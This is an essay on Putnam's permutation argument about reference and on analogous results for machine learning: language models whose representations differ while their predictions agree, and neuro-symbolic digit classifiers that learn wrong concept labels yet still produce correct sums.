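Putnam directed his arguments at metaphysical realism, which Button calls external realism. Metaphysical realists hold that the world consists largely of objects that don't depend on minds, languages or theories, and that truth is a correspondence between words and these objects. They also hold that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test anybody could devise, might be false. Putnam published the first version of his arguments in *Realism and Reason* in 1977, where he took this last claim to distinguish metaphysical realism from the mere belief that there is an ideal theory.

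Such a realist might expect evidence to determine what words refer to. Azzouni, a philosopher of mathematics, points out that Putnam always discussed "operational" and "theoretical" constraints before presenting a permutation argument. An operational constraint connects a sentence to observation or measurement, for example by requiring us to accept "Electricity is flowing through this wire" if and only if a voltmeter's needle moves. A theoretical constraint usually requires certain sentences to be true. Both kinds concern whole sentences and when we should accept them. A permuted interpretation gives every sentence the same truth value as the ordinary interpretation does in every possible world, so it satisfies both kinds of constraint equally well.

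The theorem is therefore a problem for interpretationism, the view that facts about whole sentences come first and a word refers to whatever makes best sense of those facts. Williams has emphasized that permutation arguments are effective against views of this type. A simple example is global descriptivism, which counts an interpretation as correct if it makes enough of our platitudes true. An objection to a theory that starts by connecting individual words to individual things would need a different argument.

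Lewis explains why global descriptivism looked plausible. A detective who proposes that Jack the Ripper committed certain murders introduces a name for whoever committed them. The detective can also introduce several names at once, by proposing that Jack and a partner called Jill committed the murders together. This works as long as words like "murder" already refer to something. But if we try to introduce our entire vocabulary this way, no old words are left to limit what the new ones refer to, and almost any theory will be true of almost any world. Lewis concludes that global descriptivism is at most part of the truth about reference.

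Putnam thought the problem lay with realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument as a dilemma for realists, who must say either that an ideal theory could be false or that a perfectly definite word like "cat" is massively indeterminate. Putnam regarded both options as absurd. Button warns that readers often mistake Putnam for a sceptic about meaning, when he was using such scepticism to show that his opponents' view was absurd.

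Putnam replaced metaphysical realism with internal realism, which allows questions about reference only within a language already in use. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* explains that from this perspective "chair" simply refers to chairs. Putnam thought that someone who knows how to use a language and then asks how to single out an interpretation of it is imagining a standpoint outside all languages, and that no such standpoint exists.

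The argument doesn't obviously favour any kind of anti-realism. Lewis observes that it leaves the realist's world intact, with all its objects, classes of objects and relations between words and things. Unlike traditional anti-realists, who complained that we can't reach such a world or that it doesn't exist, Putnam complained that our words can be matched to its objects in too many ways. If that is the only problem, a realist needs a way to rule out some of those matchings.

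### Just more theory

One proposal is that "cat" refers to cats rather than cherries because cats cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that this and every similar proposal just adds more sentences to the total theory. A permutation can reinterpret "cats" and "cause" together so that the added sentence, "Cats cause uses of the word 'cat'", stays true. If this just-more-theory reply is legitimate, no constraint the realist proposes can help, because the realist has to put it into words, and those words can be reinterpreted too.

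Lewis answered that a constraint on interpretations is different from the theory describing it. An interpretation can make the statement of a constraint true without meeting the constraint, and the realist requires it to meet the constraint.

Suppose that Ajax is a cat that causes people to use the name "Ajax", and Chad is a cherry that nobody has ever noticed. Take a permutation that swaps the two and leaves everything else, including the word "Ajax", in place. The sentence "Ajax causes uses of the word 'Ajax'" remains true under the permuted interpretation, because "Ajax" now refers to Chad and the new extension of "causes" pairs Chad with those uses. But Chad doesn't cause them. So if a name can refer only to something that causes its use, the permuted interpretation is wrong, even though it makes the causal theory of reference true.

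The difference is easier to see when the interpreter is not the speaker. Suppose a language model outputs the sentence "This direction in my representations stands for red lights". A permutation that preserves the truth of all the model's other outputs preserves the truth of this one too. But if researchers show the model pictures of red lights and measure how its representation moves along the direction, they find a connection between the pictures and the direction that reinterpreting the model's sentences cannot change. This does not settle whether the connection amounts to reference.

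Lewis considers two reasons why people find Putnam's reply convincing anyway. One comes from the rules of debate. A challenger asks how reference can be determinate, and a respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then asks what determines the reference of the words in that description. Repeating the constraint begs the question, and offering a new one invites the same challenge, so the respondent can't win. Following the philosopher Michael Devitt, Lewis replies that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another," so the respondent's account may still be correct. Its words may refer determinately because of the very constraint they describe.

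The other, more fundamental reason concerns what makes a theory of reference true. A natural answer is that we make it true by deciding to use words in a certain way. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". On that view, a constraint on reference holds because of something we say or think, and whatever we say or think can be added to the total theory and reinterpreted with the rest. Lewis agreed that this follows from the view, but he rejected the view itself. He held that we don't decide how reference works, any more than we decide what our words refer to once reference is working, and he regarded this as the main lesson of the paradox.

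Lewis also thought that Putnam applied the reply selectively. Putnam allowed that someone who believed in a supernatural power to grasp objects could answer the argument, though the answer would be scientifically disreputable. Lewis asked why grasping a cat with mysterious mental rays should do more for reference than holding her in one's hands, since "grasps" is as open to reinterpretation as "holds".

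The distinction between meeting a constraint and making its description true seems to me impossible to deny.

Lewis's objection defeats the claim that no constraint could fix reference, because the just-more-theory reply only shows that *stating* a constraint isn't enough. But the objection doesn't establish which constraint is right. Lewis's own proposal, that some things and classes are by nature more eligible to be referred to than others, needs a separate defence, as do the causal theories he mentions.

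Sher objects to how Putnam set up the problem. Logicians designed models to determine which sentences follow from which, and for this purpose they deliberately ignore what words like "cat" refer to. It would be strange to use models to find out what "cat" refers to. She adds that a theory of reference is already an interpreted theory. Theorists can take the word "cause" from other sciences, use it to explain reference, and later revise their understanding of causes in light of what they learn.

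Sher fairly describes how people might develop a theory of reference, and she is right that Putnam, who shared her view that theories depend on one another, couldn't demand that they start from nothing. But her account resembles the case of Lewis's detective, who could introduce a new name because the older words already referred. A permutation of the total theory reinterprets the other sciences too. Sher's reply does add a reason not to expect a theory of reference to explain all reference at once.

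### The deadlock and Putnam's change of mind

Realists accuse Putnam of begging the question by assuming that their constraints on reference are only sentences, and Putnam's defenders accuse realists of begging it by assuming that their words already refer. *The metaphysics of the model-theoretic arguments* (Hodesdon, 2018) argues that Putnam meant to expose this impasse as well as to undermine metaphysical realism. If nothing the realist says in defence can count against the opposite view, something is wrong with the debate, and Putnam advised undercutting it.

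Button has some sympathy with Putnam here. He began his book suspecting that philosophers use words like "causal" and "natural" as incantations that end a question without answering it. But his argument against the external realist depends on the realist's claim that even an ideal theory might be radically false. A realist who takes this possibility seriously must worry that our beliefs about the world are mostly mistaken. Button argues that the same attitude leads to the worry that our words don't refer to anything in particular. This second worry is incoherent, because if it were justified, nobody could use words to express it.

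The argument challenges realists who take the possibility of radical error seriously. It is weaker against those who say only that an ideal theory could be false and see no reason to think that ours is false about reference. Button claims only partial success. He recommends neither external nor internal realism, and ends up with a position "vaguely in-between".

In work published in 2018, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raised a challenge that Lewis's distinction doesn't resolve. He grants that some properties are natural and asks why it is better to theorize in terms of them. One can define a rival to naturalness, which favours artificial classifications such as "green before 2030, blue after", and a rival to value, by which theories that use those classifications count as better. The realist has to explain why we should prefer the ordinary standard. Even a realist who has correctly identified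 what fixes reference would still have to answer Dasgupta's question, because it is about why the distinction matters.

Putnam eventually gave up both internal realism and the model-theoretic case for it. In his Dewey Lectures of 1994, he traced the whole problem to the assumption that in perception the mind deals directly only with its own inner states, and so needs something to connect them with the things outside. Without this assumption, he argued, there is no general mystery about how people can talk about cats, because they see cats all the time. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia entry, other arguments from his internal realist period, including some against scepticism, survive this change of mind.

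The theorem still holds. A permutation that preserves the truth of "A cat is on a mat" will also preserve the truth of "I see a cat on a mat", with "see" reinterpreted to match. The later Putnam argued that people's contact with cats doesn't consist in the truth of such sentences. On this he had come close to Lewis, who also held that what people say and think doesn't by itself determine what they refer to. Lewis looked for the missing factor in the objects, though, while Putnam found it in ordinary perception.

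## Two language models with the same predictions

One can change all of a language model's internal vectors at once without changing any of its predictions, which is similar to what Putnam did to a language. For language models, a converse theorem also limits how far the vectors of two models can differ if their predictions always agree.

### Changing all the vectors together

Most language models make their predictions in the same way at the last step. The network converts the text so far, x, into its representation f(x), and it stores a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. The score of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which one gets by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The probability of y is proportional to the exponential of its score:

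p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Take a model whose vectors have two coordinates and whose vocabulary consists of "cat", "dog" and "fish". To get a second model, multiply f(x) for every text by the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first. Then multiply every token's vector by the inverse transpose of A, which is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]. For one particular text, the two models might look like this:

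| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| g(cat) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| g(dog) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| g(fish) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Score of "cat" | 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 | 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2 |
| Score of "dog" | 2·0 + 1·1 = 1 | 3·0 + 1·1 = 1 |
| Score of "fish" | 0 | 0 |

Both models give "cat" a probability of 67 per cent, "dog" 24 per cent and "fish" 9 per cent. Their predictions match for every text and every invertible matrix A, because (Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g. The change in the token vectors cancels the change in f, just as the change in "points to" cancelled the exchange of names in the chain of three objects.

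The geometry does change. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" are at right angles in the first model and 135 degrees apart in the second.

### The converse

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under one condition, these linear changes are the only ones possible. The proof starts with the logarithm of p(cat|x)/p(fish|x), which equals f(x)·(g(cat) − g(fish)) because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. If two models make the same predictions, this number is the same in both, and so is the corresponding number for every other pair of tokens. If the vectors have M coordinates, M suitable pairs give M linear equations connecting f(x) in one model with f′(x) in the other. Solving them gives f′(x) = Af(x), where the matrix A is the same for every text because it depends only on the token vectors.

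The condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, is that the M differences between token vectors are linearly independent in both models, so that the equations have a unique solution. In the example, "cat" minus "fish" is (1, 0) and "dog" minus "fish" is (0, 1), which is enough for two coordinates. Without "fish", the condition would fail because the only difference left would be (1, −1). Then f(x) = (7, 6) would give "cat" and "dog" exactly the same probabilities as f(x) = (2, 1). With "fish" in the vocabulary, moving f(x) from (2, 1) to (7, 6) cuts the probability of "fish" from 9 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

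The condition is easy for real language models to meet because they have far more tokens than coordinates. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with around a thousand coordinates. Roeder and colleagues also trained a small word-prediction model twice, using vectors with two coordinates so that they could plot them. The two plots looked different, but a linear transformation fitted afterwards brought one close to the other.

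However, the result requires perfect agreement, which is a strong condition, and it doesn't carry over to models that agree almost perfectly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close, by the usual measure of the difference between probability distributions, even when no linear transformation connects their representations.

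An example with four tokens in a plane shows how. Let the vectors for "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird" point north, east, south and west, each with length 10. When the next word is "cat", the representation f(x) points north with length 1, and likewise for the others. In a second model, "dog" and "fish" trade places, and so do the representations of texts whose next word is "dog" or "fish". Both models predict the right word with a probability of more than 99.99 per cent, and they differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong words. After a text whose next word is "cat", the first model gives "dog" a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and "fish" about 1 in 485 million, while the second model swaps these two probabilities. But no linear map turns the first model's representations into the second's, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and the "cat" and "fish" representations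 are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second. Making the token vectors longer brings the two models' predictions even closer without changing the representations.

This resembles Putnam's argument more than the exact theorem does, because the two models differ by a permutation. It also seems to happen in practice. Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on the same data sometimes had quite dissimilar representations despite similar accuracy, apparently for the same reason. They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this standard must have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to one another. So what the predictions determine about the vectors depends heavily on the probabilities of words that almost never come next.

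### Models of different sizes

An invertible matrix can't relate a model with 1,000 coordinates to one with 2,000. Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to models with different numbers of coordinates and drop the diversity condition.

Suppose a model's representations have three coordinates, but the differences between its token vectors all lie in a horizontal plane. The height of f(x) above the plane then has no effect on any prediction. A second model could make the same predictions even if its heights varied arbitrarily from text to text, and a third could make them with only two coordinates. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect predictions. These parts therefore have the same number of dimensions in both models. The rest of the vectors can differ in any way,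 including non-linearly.

They then ask which linear patterns all models with the same predictions must share. One pattern concerns questions added to a text, such as "What is the written language?" after "All roads lead to Rome". A model represents the question linearly if multiplying the text's representation by a matrix and adding a vector gives the representation of the text plus question, as far as it matters for the answer. The matrix and vector may depend on the question but must be the same for every text. If one model has this property, all models with the same predictions have it, provided that it involves only the parts of the representations that affect predictions. The same is true of linear probing, which here means reading off from the text's representation how likely the model would be to answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?"

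Parallel steps are less robust. If the step from g(easy) to g(easiest) is parallel to the step from g(lucky) to g(luckiest) in one model, the steps in another model with the same predictions are guaranteed to be parallel only after we remove the components that don't affect predictions. The remaining components of the two steps are parallel exactly when, across all texts, the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are proportional to the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest". A superlative direction is therefore a regularity in the predictions, and any model that makes those predictions will have it.

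Marconato and colleagues point out that their definitions apply to any strings, so "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be related in the same way as another pair of meaningless strings. They also note that researchers keep finding parallel steps in plots of whole vectors, where the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Something else, perhaps the training algorithm or the architecture, must be narrowing the range of models that people get in practice.

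### Latent concepts and their names

So far the theorems compare one model's vectors with another's. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the vectors with concepts. They assume that a latent variable c, which combines the values of all the relevant concepts, generates both the text x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c),

with the sum running over all possible values of c. Under further conditions they derive the formula already familiar from *Concept Component Analysis*, f(x) ≈ Av + b, where v here lists the logarithm of p(c|x) for every value of c. The matrix A has one column for each value. Up to a fixed linear transformation, the entries of a column are the amounts by which seeing one token rather than another raises the probability of that value.

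As in that paper, the text (here together with the next token) must leave almost no doubt about c, and the probabilities of c's values must change very little from one token to another. Liu and colleagues concede that the second requirement is hard to verify. It is also in tension with the formula, because A consists of those changes, and if they are tiny, Av will tend to be tiny too.

Even if all the conditions hold, however, one can relabel the values of c. Suppose that there are two concepts, tense (past or present) and topic (sport or politics), and so four combined values:

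| Value of c | p(c\|x) for one text | Column of A | After exchanging the last two labels | New column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, sport | 0.72 | a₁ | 0.72 | a₁ |
| Past, politics | 0.18 | a₂ | 0.18 | a₂ |
| Present, sport | 0.08 | a₃ | 0.02 | a₄ |
| Present, politics | 0.02 | a₄ | 0.08 | a₃ |

The vector Av is a₁ log 0.72 + a₂ log 0.18 + a₃ log 0.08 + a₄ log 0.02. The exchange only reverses the order of the last two terms, so Av is unchanged. The distribution of the data is also unchanged, because the formula for p(x, y) is a sum over all the values of c. The theorem's conditions involve only sums and maxima over these values, so they hold after the exchange if they held before. The same is true for any permutation of the values.

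The permutation in the table leaves tense alone but replaces topic with a mixture of topic and tense. The mixture's value "sport" covers past-tense texts about sport and present-tense texts about politics. Of the 24 permutations, only eight merely rename the tenses, rename the topics or exchange the two concepts. The other sixteen produce mixtures like this one, and the theorem holds for the mixtures as well as for tense and topic.

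We can exclude the mixtures by requiring each concept to have its own direction. To get separate directions, Liu and colleagues treat log p(c|x) as a sum of one term for the concept and another for everything else. This works for tense and topic in the table, because each probability is the product of one for tense and one for topic, as 0.72 is 0.9 times 0.8. It can't also work for tense and the mixture unless the text leaves sport and politics equally likely. The eight renamings, however, still meet the requirement, so the mathematics doesn't determine which variable is tense or which of its values is the past.

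Liu and colleagues ask in their title whether predicting the next token is enough to learn "human-interpretable concepts". Their theorem shows that, if its conditions hold, prediction is enough to recover a linear function of the log-probabilities of *whatever* latent variable generated the text. The concepts are human-interpretable because Liu and colleagues define the latent variables that way in their model. In their experiments, they take 27 kinds of word pairs compiled by other researchers, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress", compute the average step for each kind, and train a linear classifier for each. In several families of language models, each classifier lined up well with the step for its own kind of pair and much less with the others. This is decent evidence that people's categories correspond to separate directions, although people supplied the word pairs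 used to identify those directions.

Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect human concepts in particular. People wrote the text, so it reflects their simplified picture of the world. That seems right, but it is a claim about where the data came from, and the proof doesn't use it.

### How close the likeness is

The theorem about predictions and the argument about referents have the same outline, and they differ in what may move:

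| | Quine and Putnam | Models with the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The truth value of every sentence | The probability of every token after every text |
| What varies | The referents of the words | The vectors for texts and tokens |
| Which changes work | Any one-to-one exchange | Invertible linear maps, where diversity holds |
| What compensates | The extensions of the predicates | The token vectors |
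| What is fixed at the far end | No referent | Every text and every token |

The restriction to linear maps comes from the dot product. If a model could use any function r to turn f(x) into predictions, we could replace f with h(f) for any invertible h, linear or not, and replace r with a function that first undoes h and then applies r. The predictions would stay the same, and we would have as much freedom as in Putnam's argument. The dot product prevents this because it is a fixed part of the model's definition.

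The rule is looser for a network's earlier layers, because the later layers turn their vectors into predictions in a non-linear way. Nelson and colleagues can still prove that these vectors are nearly the same from one training run to the next, up to a rigid transformation, but only by limiting how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. The guarantee depends on this limit because the later layers can compensate for differences in the vectors. If distances can change by a factor of at most 1 + L, the error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is zero when L is zero but already about 0.14 when L is 0.01.

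The last row of the table matters more for reference. Putnam could exchange the objects that words refer to, whereas a vector inside a language model lies between a text and a token, both of which are fixed. Using g(cat) as the vector for "dog" would make the model print the wrong word. This constrains quite tightly how the vectors relate to strings, but not what the strings refer to. The theorem doesn't determine whether the string "cat" refers to cats or to cherries, and exchanging cats and cherries as referents would leave every text and every probability unchanged.

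### Notation or indeterminacy

One might conclude from this that linear freedom has nothing to do with reference. Twenty degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody thinks the two scales make temperature indeterminate. Marconato and colleagues suggest a similar comparison in a footnote, to the principle in physics that laws should not depend on the choice of coordinates.

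The comparison also holds up when we intervene on a model. Adding (0, 1) to f(x) in the first model of the cat-and-dog example gives (2, 2), and "cat" and "dog" both score 2. The corresponding step in the second model is A times (0, 1), which is (1, 1). Adding it gives (4, 2), and both words again score 2. The steps differ but have the same effect on the predictions. If the step in the first model stood for a concept, it would be hard to deny that the corresponding step in the second did too. We can use A to translate any assignment of concepts from one model to the other, and we never have to choose between them.

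However, people often attach concepts to features of a model that A does change. In the first model, the first coordinate of f(x) is always the score of "cat", so someone might reasonably say that it stands for how well "cat" would fit. In the second model, the same statement would be false, because the first coordinate is always the sum of the scores of "cat" and "dog". Since the two models make the same predictions, a model's predictions can't support claims about single coordinates or about the angles between token vectors.

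This is a good reason to be careful about such claims, but it isn't a case of Quine's inscrutability of reference. Anyone who can inspect the model can find out which coordinates it uses, and so whether the statement about the first coordinate is true of that model. The network's weights determine this even though its predictions don't, whereas Quine held that there is no further fact of this kind about what a word refers to.

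A Quinean might reply that the two cases are alike, because Quine thought that only structure matters to a theory, which would make exchanging rabbits for their cosmic complements just a change of notation too. I think the cases differ, because rabbits and their complements are different things whatever anyone's theory says about them, and most people would want to know which they are talking about. The vectors (2, 1) and (3, 1) are also different, but each matters to its model only through the scores it produces, and those are the same. Picking one vector as the real representation would be like picking 20°C over 68°F as the real temperature.

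So the linear freedom is a matter of notation. But a formula for converting between temperature scales doesn't establish that either scale measures temperature. People first had to connect the scales to thermometers and to hot and cold things. Similarly, A guarantees that two models' directions stand for the same things if they stand for anything, but it doesn't establish whether they do or what they stand for. The indeterminacy closest to Quine's is in the names of the latent concepts, and it remains after allowing for every change of coordinates.

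### The inherent ambiguity argument

*Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) applies a relabelling argument to language models without mentioning Quine or Putnam. It treats a language as a one-to-one mapping between a set K of concepts and a set W of words, ignoring synonyms and ambiguous words. What people want to say and the rules of syntax determine the probability of each word in each context. According to Nissani, a speaker learns the concepts, the mapping and the probabilities, while a language model is given the words in advance and learns only the probabilities.

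Nissani then imagines two communities in very different worlds, such as human beings and a species of intelligent ants, with no concepts in common. He argues that both could have the same number of concepts, and that their words could follow one another with the same probabilities. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, their words might also be the same strings. A model trained on the human texts would then be just like one trained on the ants' texts, and nothing it had learned could determine whether a word refers to a human concept or an ant one. He concludes that the model's words are completely detached from concepts, and that language models can't understand what they produce.

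The weakest step in the set-up is the claim that the probabilities could match. Nissani supports it with the maxim "what exists, is possible". But the fact that human beings produce a set of probabilities doesn't show that creatures with quite different concepts and lives could produce the same ones. The patterns in human texts depend on how human concepts are related, for example on the fact that cats chase mice and get wet in the rain. For the probabilities to match, all the ants' concepts would need to be related in matching ways.

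Putnam's permutation theorem can repair this step. We can replace the ants with two interpretations of the human texts, one in terms of cats and mice and one in terms of their proxies, with every relation adjusted to match. The relations are then guaranteed to correspond, and because the texts are the same, the probabilities are too. In this version Nissani's premise is correct, and the probabilities of words don't determine what the words refer to.

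Nissani's conclusion needs more than that, because it assumes that only what a model has learned could give its words reference. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) oppose the argument that a model's words can't refer because its inputs are only strings of symbols. They draw on externalism, a tradition going back to Saul Kripke and Putnam's own earlier work, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker. On this view, two models with identical weights could refer to different things. The model in Nissani's story learned from human texts and not from the ants', even though nothing inside the model records this. Whether such a history is enough for reference is a question for causal theories, but Nissani gives no reason to disregard the history.

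Exempting human beings is also a problem. Nissani says that people escape the ambiguity because they have learned K and its connection with words. He has in mind something like the human brain cells researchers have found that respond to one particular person, whether in a picture or by name. But a brain cell, too, could stand for the person, the person's surface or some more exotic proxy, because the pattern of connections among the cells fits all of these. If people escape the ambiguity, it is presumably because they see and touch things. Nissani in effect agrees, since he counts relations to the physical world as part of what comes with K. Having a set of concepts in one's head wouldn't be enough without those relations.

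Nissani also holds that language models have no internal representations of concepts and the relations among them, but this doesn't follow from the ambiguity. The theorem of Liu and colleagues gives conditions under which a model that only predicts tokens would acquire a linear image of the latent concepts' probabilities. Such a model would have much of K's structure, but nothing in it would determine which concept is which. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) attributes to language models both inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, and referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. The ambiguity argument is no objection to inferential semantics, since the two communities' words are related in the same way. It carries some weight against referential semantics, but only if nothing besides the probabilities could determine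 what a model's words refer to.

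## A digit classifier that adds correctly with the wrong digits

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network names the concepts in an input, and a program with fixed rules computes an answer from the names. The answers can always be right even if the names stand for the wrong things. A standard test uses pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classifies each image as a digit from 0 to 9, and the program adds the two digits. In training, the designers check only the sum, not the individual digits.

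DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, works with probabilities. If x is the input, c a combination of concepts and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer, the probability of the answer y is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x),

where the sum runs over every c for which β(c) = y. Training adjusts the network to make the correct answers more probable. A network that reads 4 and 5 as 6 and 3 still gets 9, so this example does nothing to correct it.

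Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview of symbol grounding why designers tend to miss this. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol's name matches its meaning because the programmer uses it that way, and designers expect the same of a trained system. But a system given ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right might learn to use the first set for the right digit and the second for the left, because swapping the digits doesn't change their sum.

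### Relabellings that keep the answers correct

A relabelling α takes the concepts that are really in an input to the ones that the network reports. It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes some of the concepts and yet β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data. Suppose that the images show only 0s and 1s, and that the network swaps the two digits in both positions:

| True digits | Reported digits | Exclusive or: correct answer | Answer after the swap | Sum: correct answer | Answer after the swap |
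|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

"Exclusive or" gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't affect whether the digits differ, so every answer stays correct, however much training data there is. Under addition, the swap turns c₁ + c₂ into (1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂), which is 2 − y if the correct sum is y. Since 2 − y equals y only when y is 1, the swap fits the training data only if every pair sums to 1.

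In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) trained 20 networks on a similar task, where the concepts are whether each digit is odd or even and the answer is whether one is odd and the other even. In 55 per cent of the runs, about what chance would produce, the network confidently labelled odd digits even. They then averaged each network's probabilities with those of the same network with "odd" and "even" swapped. The average gives each label a probability of one half but still preserves whether the two images match. The stated uncertainty is then accurate, and one can't do better without outside help.

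The wrong names can cause errors on a later task. The exclusive or of three digits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. Swapping 0 and 1 turns n ones into 3 − n, which is odd exactly when n is even. So a network that swapped the names and still got every pair right would get every triple wrong.

The self-driving car from the opening section must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because "or" is symmetrical, its network could also label every pedestrian as a red light, and vice versa, without causing a wrong stop.

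### Counting shortcuts and removing them

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count these relabellings. They assume that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. If every combination of concepts occurs in training, α can send each combination to any combination with the same answer. A group of n combinations that share an answer can therefore be relabelled in nⁿ ways, and the total is the product of these numbers over all the answers. In the driving example, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 relabellings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, most of which merge concepts instead of exchanging them, for example by reporting only a red light whenever the car has to stop.

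The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture, and designers can try to reduce it by changing any of these. For example, they can also train the network to reconstruct the image from its output, which rules out merging but leaves six relabellings in the driving example.

With digits, one network can also classify each image separately. For the exclusive or of three digits, there are 65,536 relabellings with no restriction, 576 without merging, and only the correct one with a shared network. For the sum of two digits, when all 100 pairs occur in training, a shared network reduces the number from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to one. This is because a shared network gives two 4s the same label, and that label added to itself must equal 8, so it must be 4.

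Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog and two other methods, semantic loss and logic tensor networks, which penalize a network for outputs that break the rules. For each method, they collected 30 networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly. Without sharing, all the exclusive-or networks and between 83 and 100 per cent of the addition networks, depending on the method, had learned a shortcut, but none of the networks with sharing had.

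But sharing is not enough if most pairs are missing from the training data. In another experiment, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, which never combined an even digit with an odd one:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

Suppose a network swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 9. It reads 4 + 6 as 9 + 1 and 3 + 9 as 8 + 4, and all the sums above are still correct even though every digit is wrong. The mistake appears only with new pairs such as 1 and 2, which the network reads as 6 and 7, so the program outputs 13 instead of 3.

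Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, count 35 shortcuts for these sums, and this exchange is the only one that doesn't merge any digits. (The 2023 paper gives 49 solutions including the correct one, but solving the equations gives 36, which agrees with the later count.)

The table shows how well the networks identified the digits in this experiment and in another that used only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The scores are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and they take into account both missed digits and false identifications. All the networks read each image separately.

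| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The same, with some images of 4 and 9 labelled | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| The same labels, with a penalty for using some digits much more than others | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| The same labels and penalty, with reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Three pairs, sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
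| Three pairs, products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Three pairs, sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

When trained only on sums, the networks in the first row misread almost every digit but scored between 85 and 99 on the sums.

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough to determine every digit. If the network classifies 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 determines 6 and 4 + 8 = 12 determines 8, and these two determine 0 and 2. The label for 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way. In practice, the labels achieved little without the penalty. Even if a remedy leaves only one perfect solution, it can fail because training may never reach that solution.

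Adding a second rule worked much better. With the three sums alone, a network can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products alone don't constrain how it reads the digit 2, because 0 × 2 is 0 whatever value the 2 is given. Together, the sums and products allow only the correct reading, and all three methods learned it.

Real driving scenes are harder. On a dataset of dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71 for the actions and 39 for the concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the action score to 68. These labels serve as anchors, and people have to provide them for thousands of images. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues still list finding effective remedies that require little labelling as an open problem.

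### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Takemura and colleagues treat the network's labels as unknowns in a constraint satisfaction problem, a puzzle like sudoku where you fill in values without breaking any rule. The system has no shortcuts if the intended labelling is the only solution.

A single alternative labelling proves that a shortcut exists, and it is easy to check. Proving that no shortcut exists requires ruling out every alternative, which Takemura and colleagues show is coNP-complete. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly recognize logical formulas that cannot be satisfied, and nobody has found one. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a formula. Finding the smallest set of labels from a given list that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

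These results concern the worst case. On eight benchmark tasks, their program found alternative labellings in about half a second or less, although it stopped after 10,000. Two labels were enough to rule out the alternatives for the 16 sums, but the driving task needed 21 for its 21 concepts, so the designers would have to supply the whole interpretation. The figure of 21 is probably too high, because the program used only a few artificial examples as constraints for that task.

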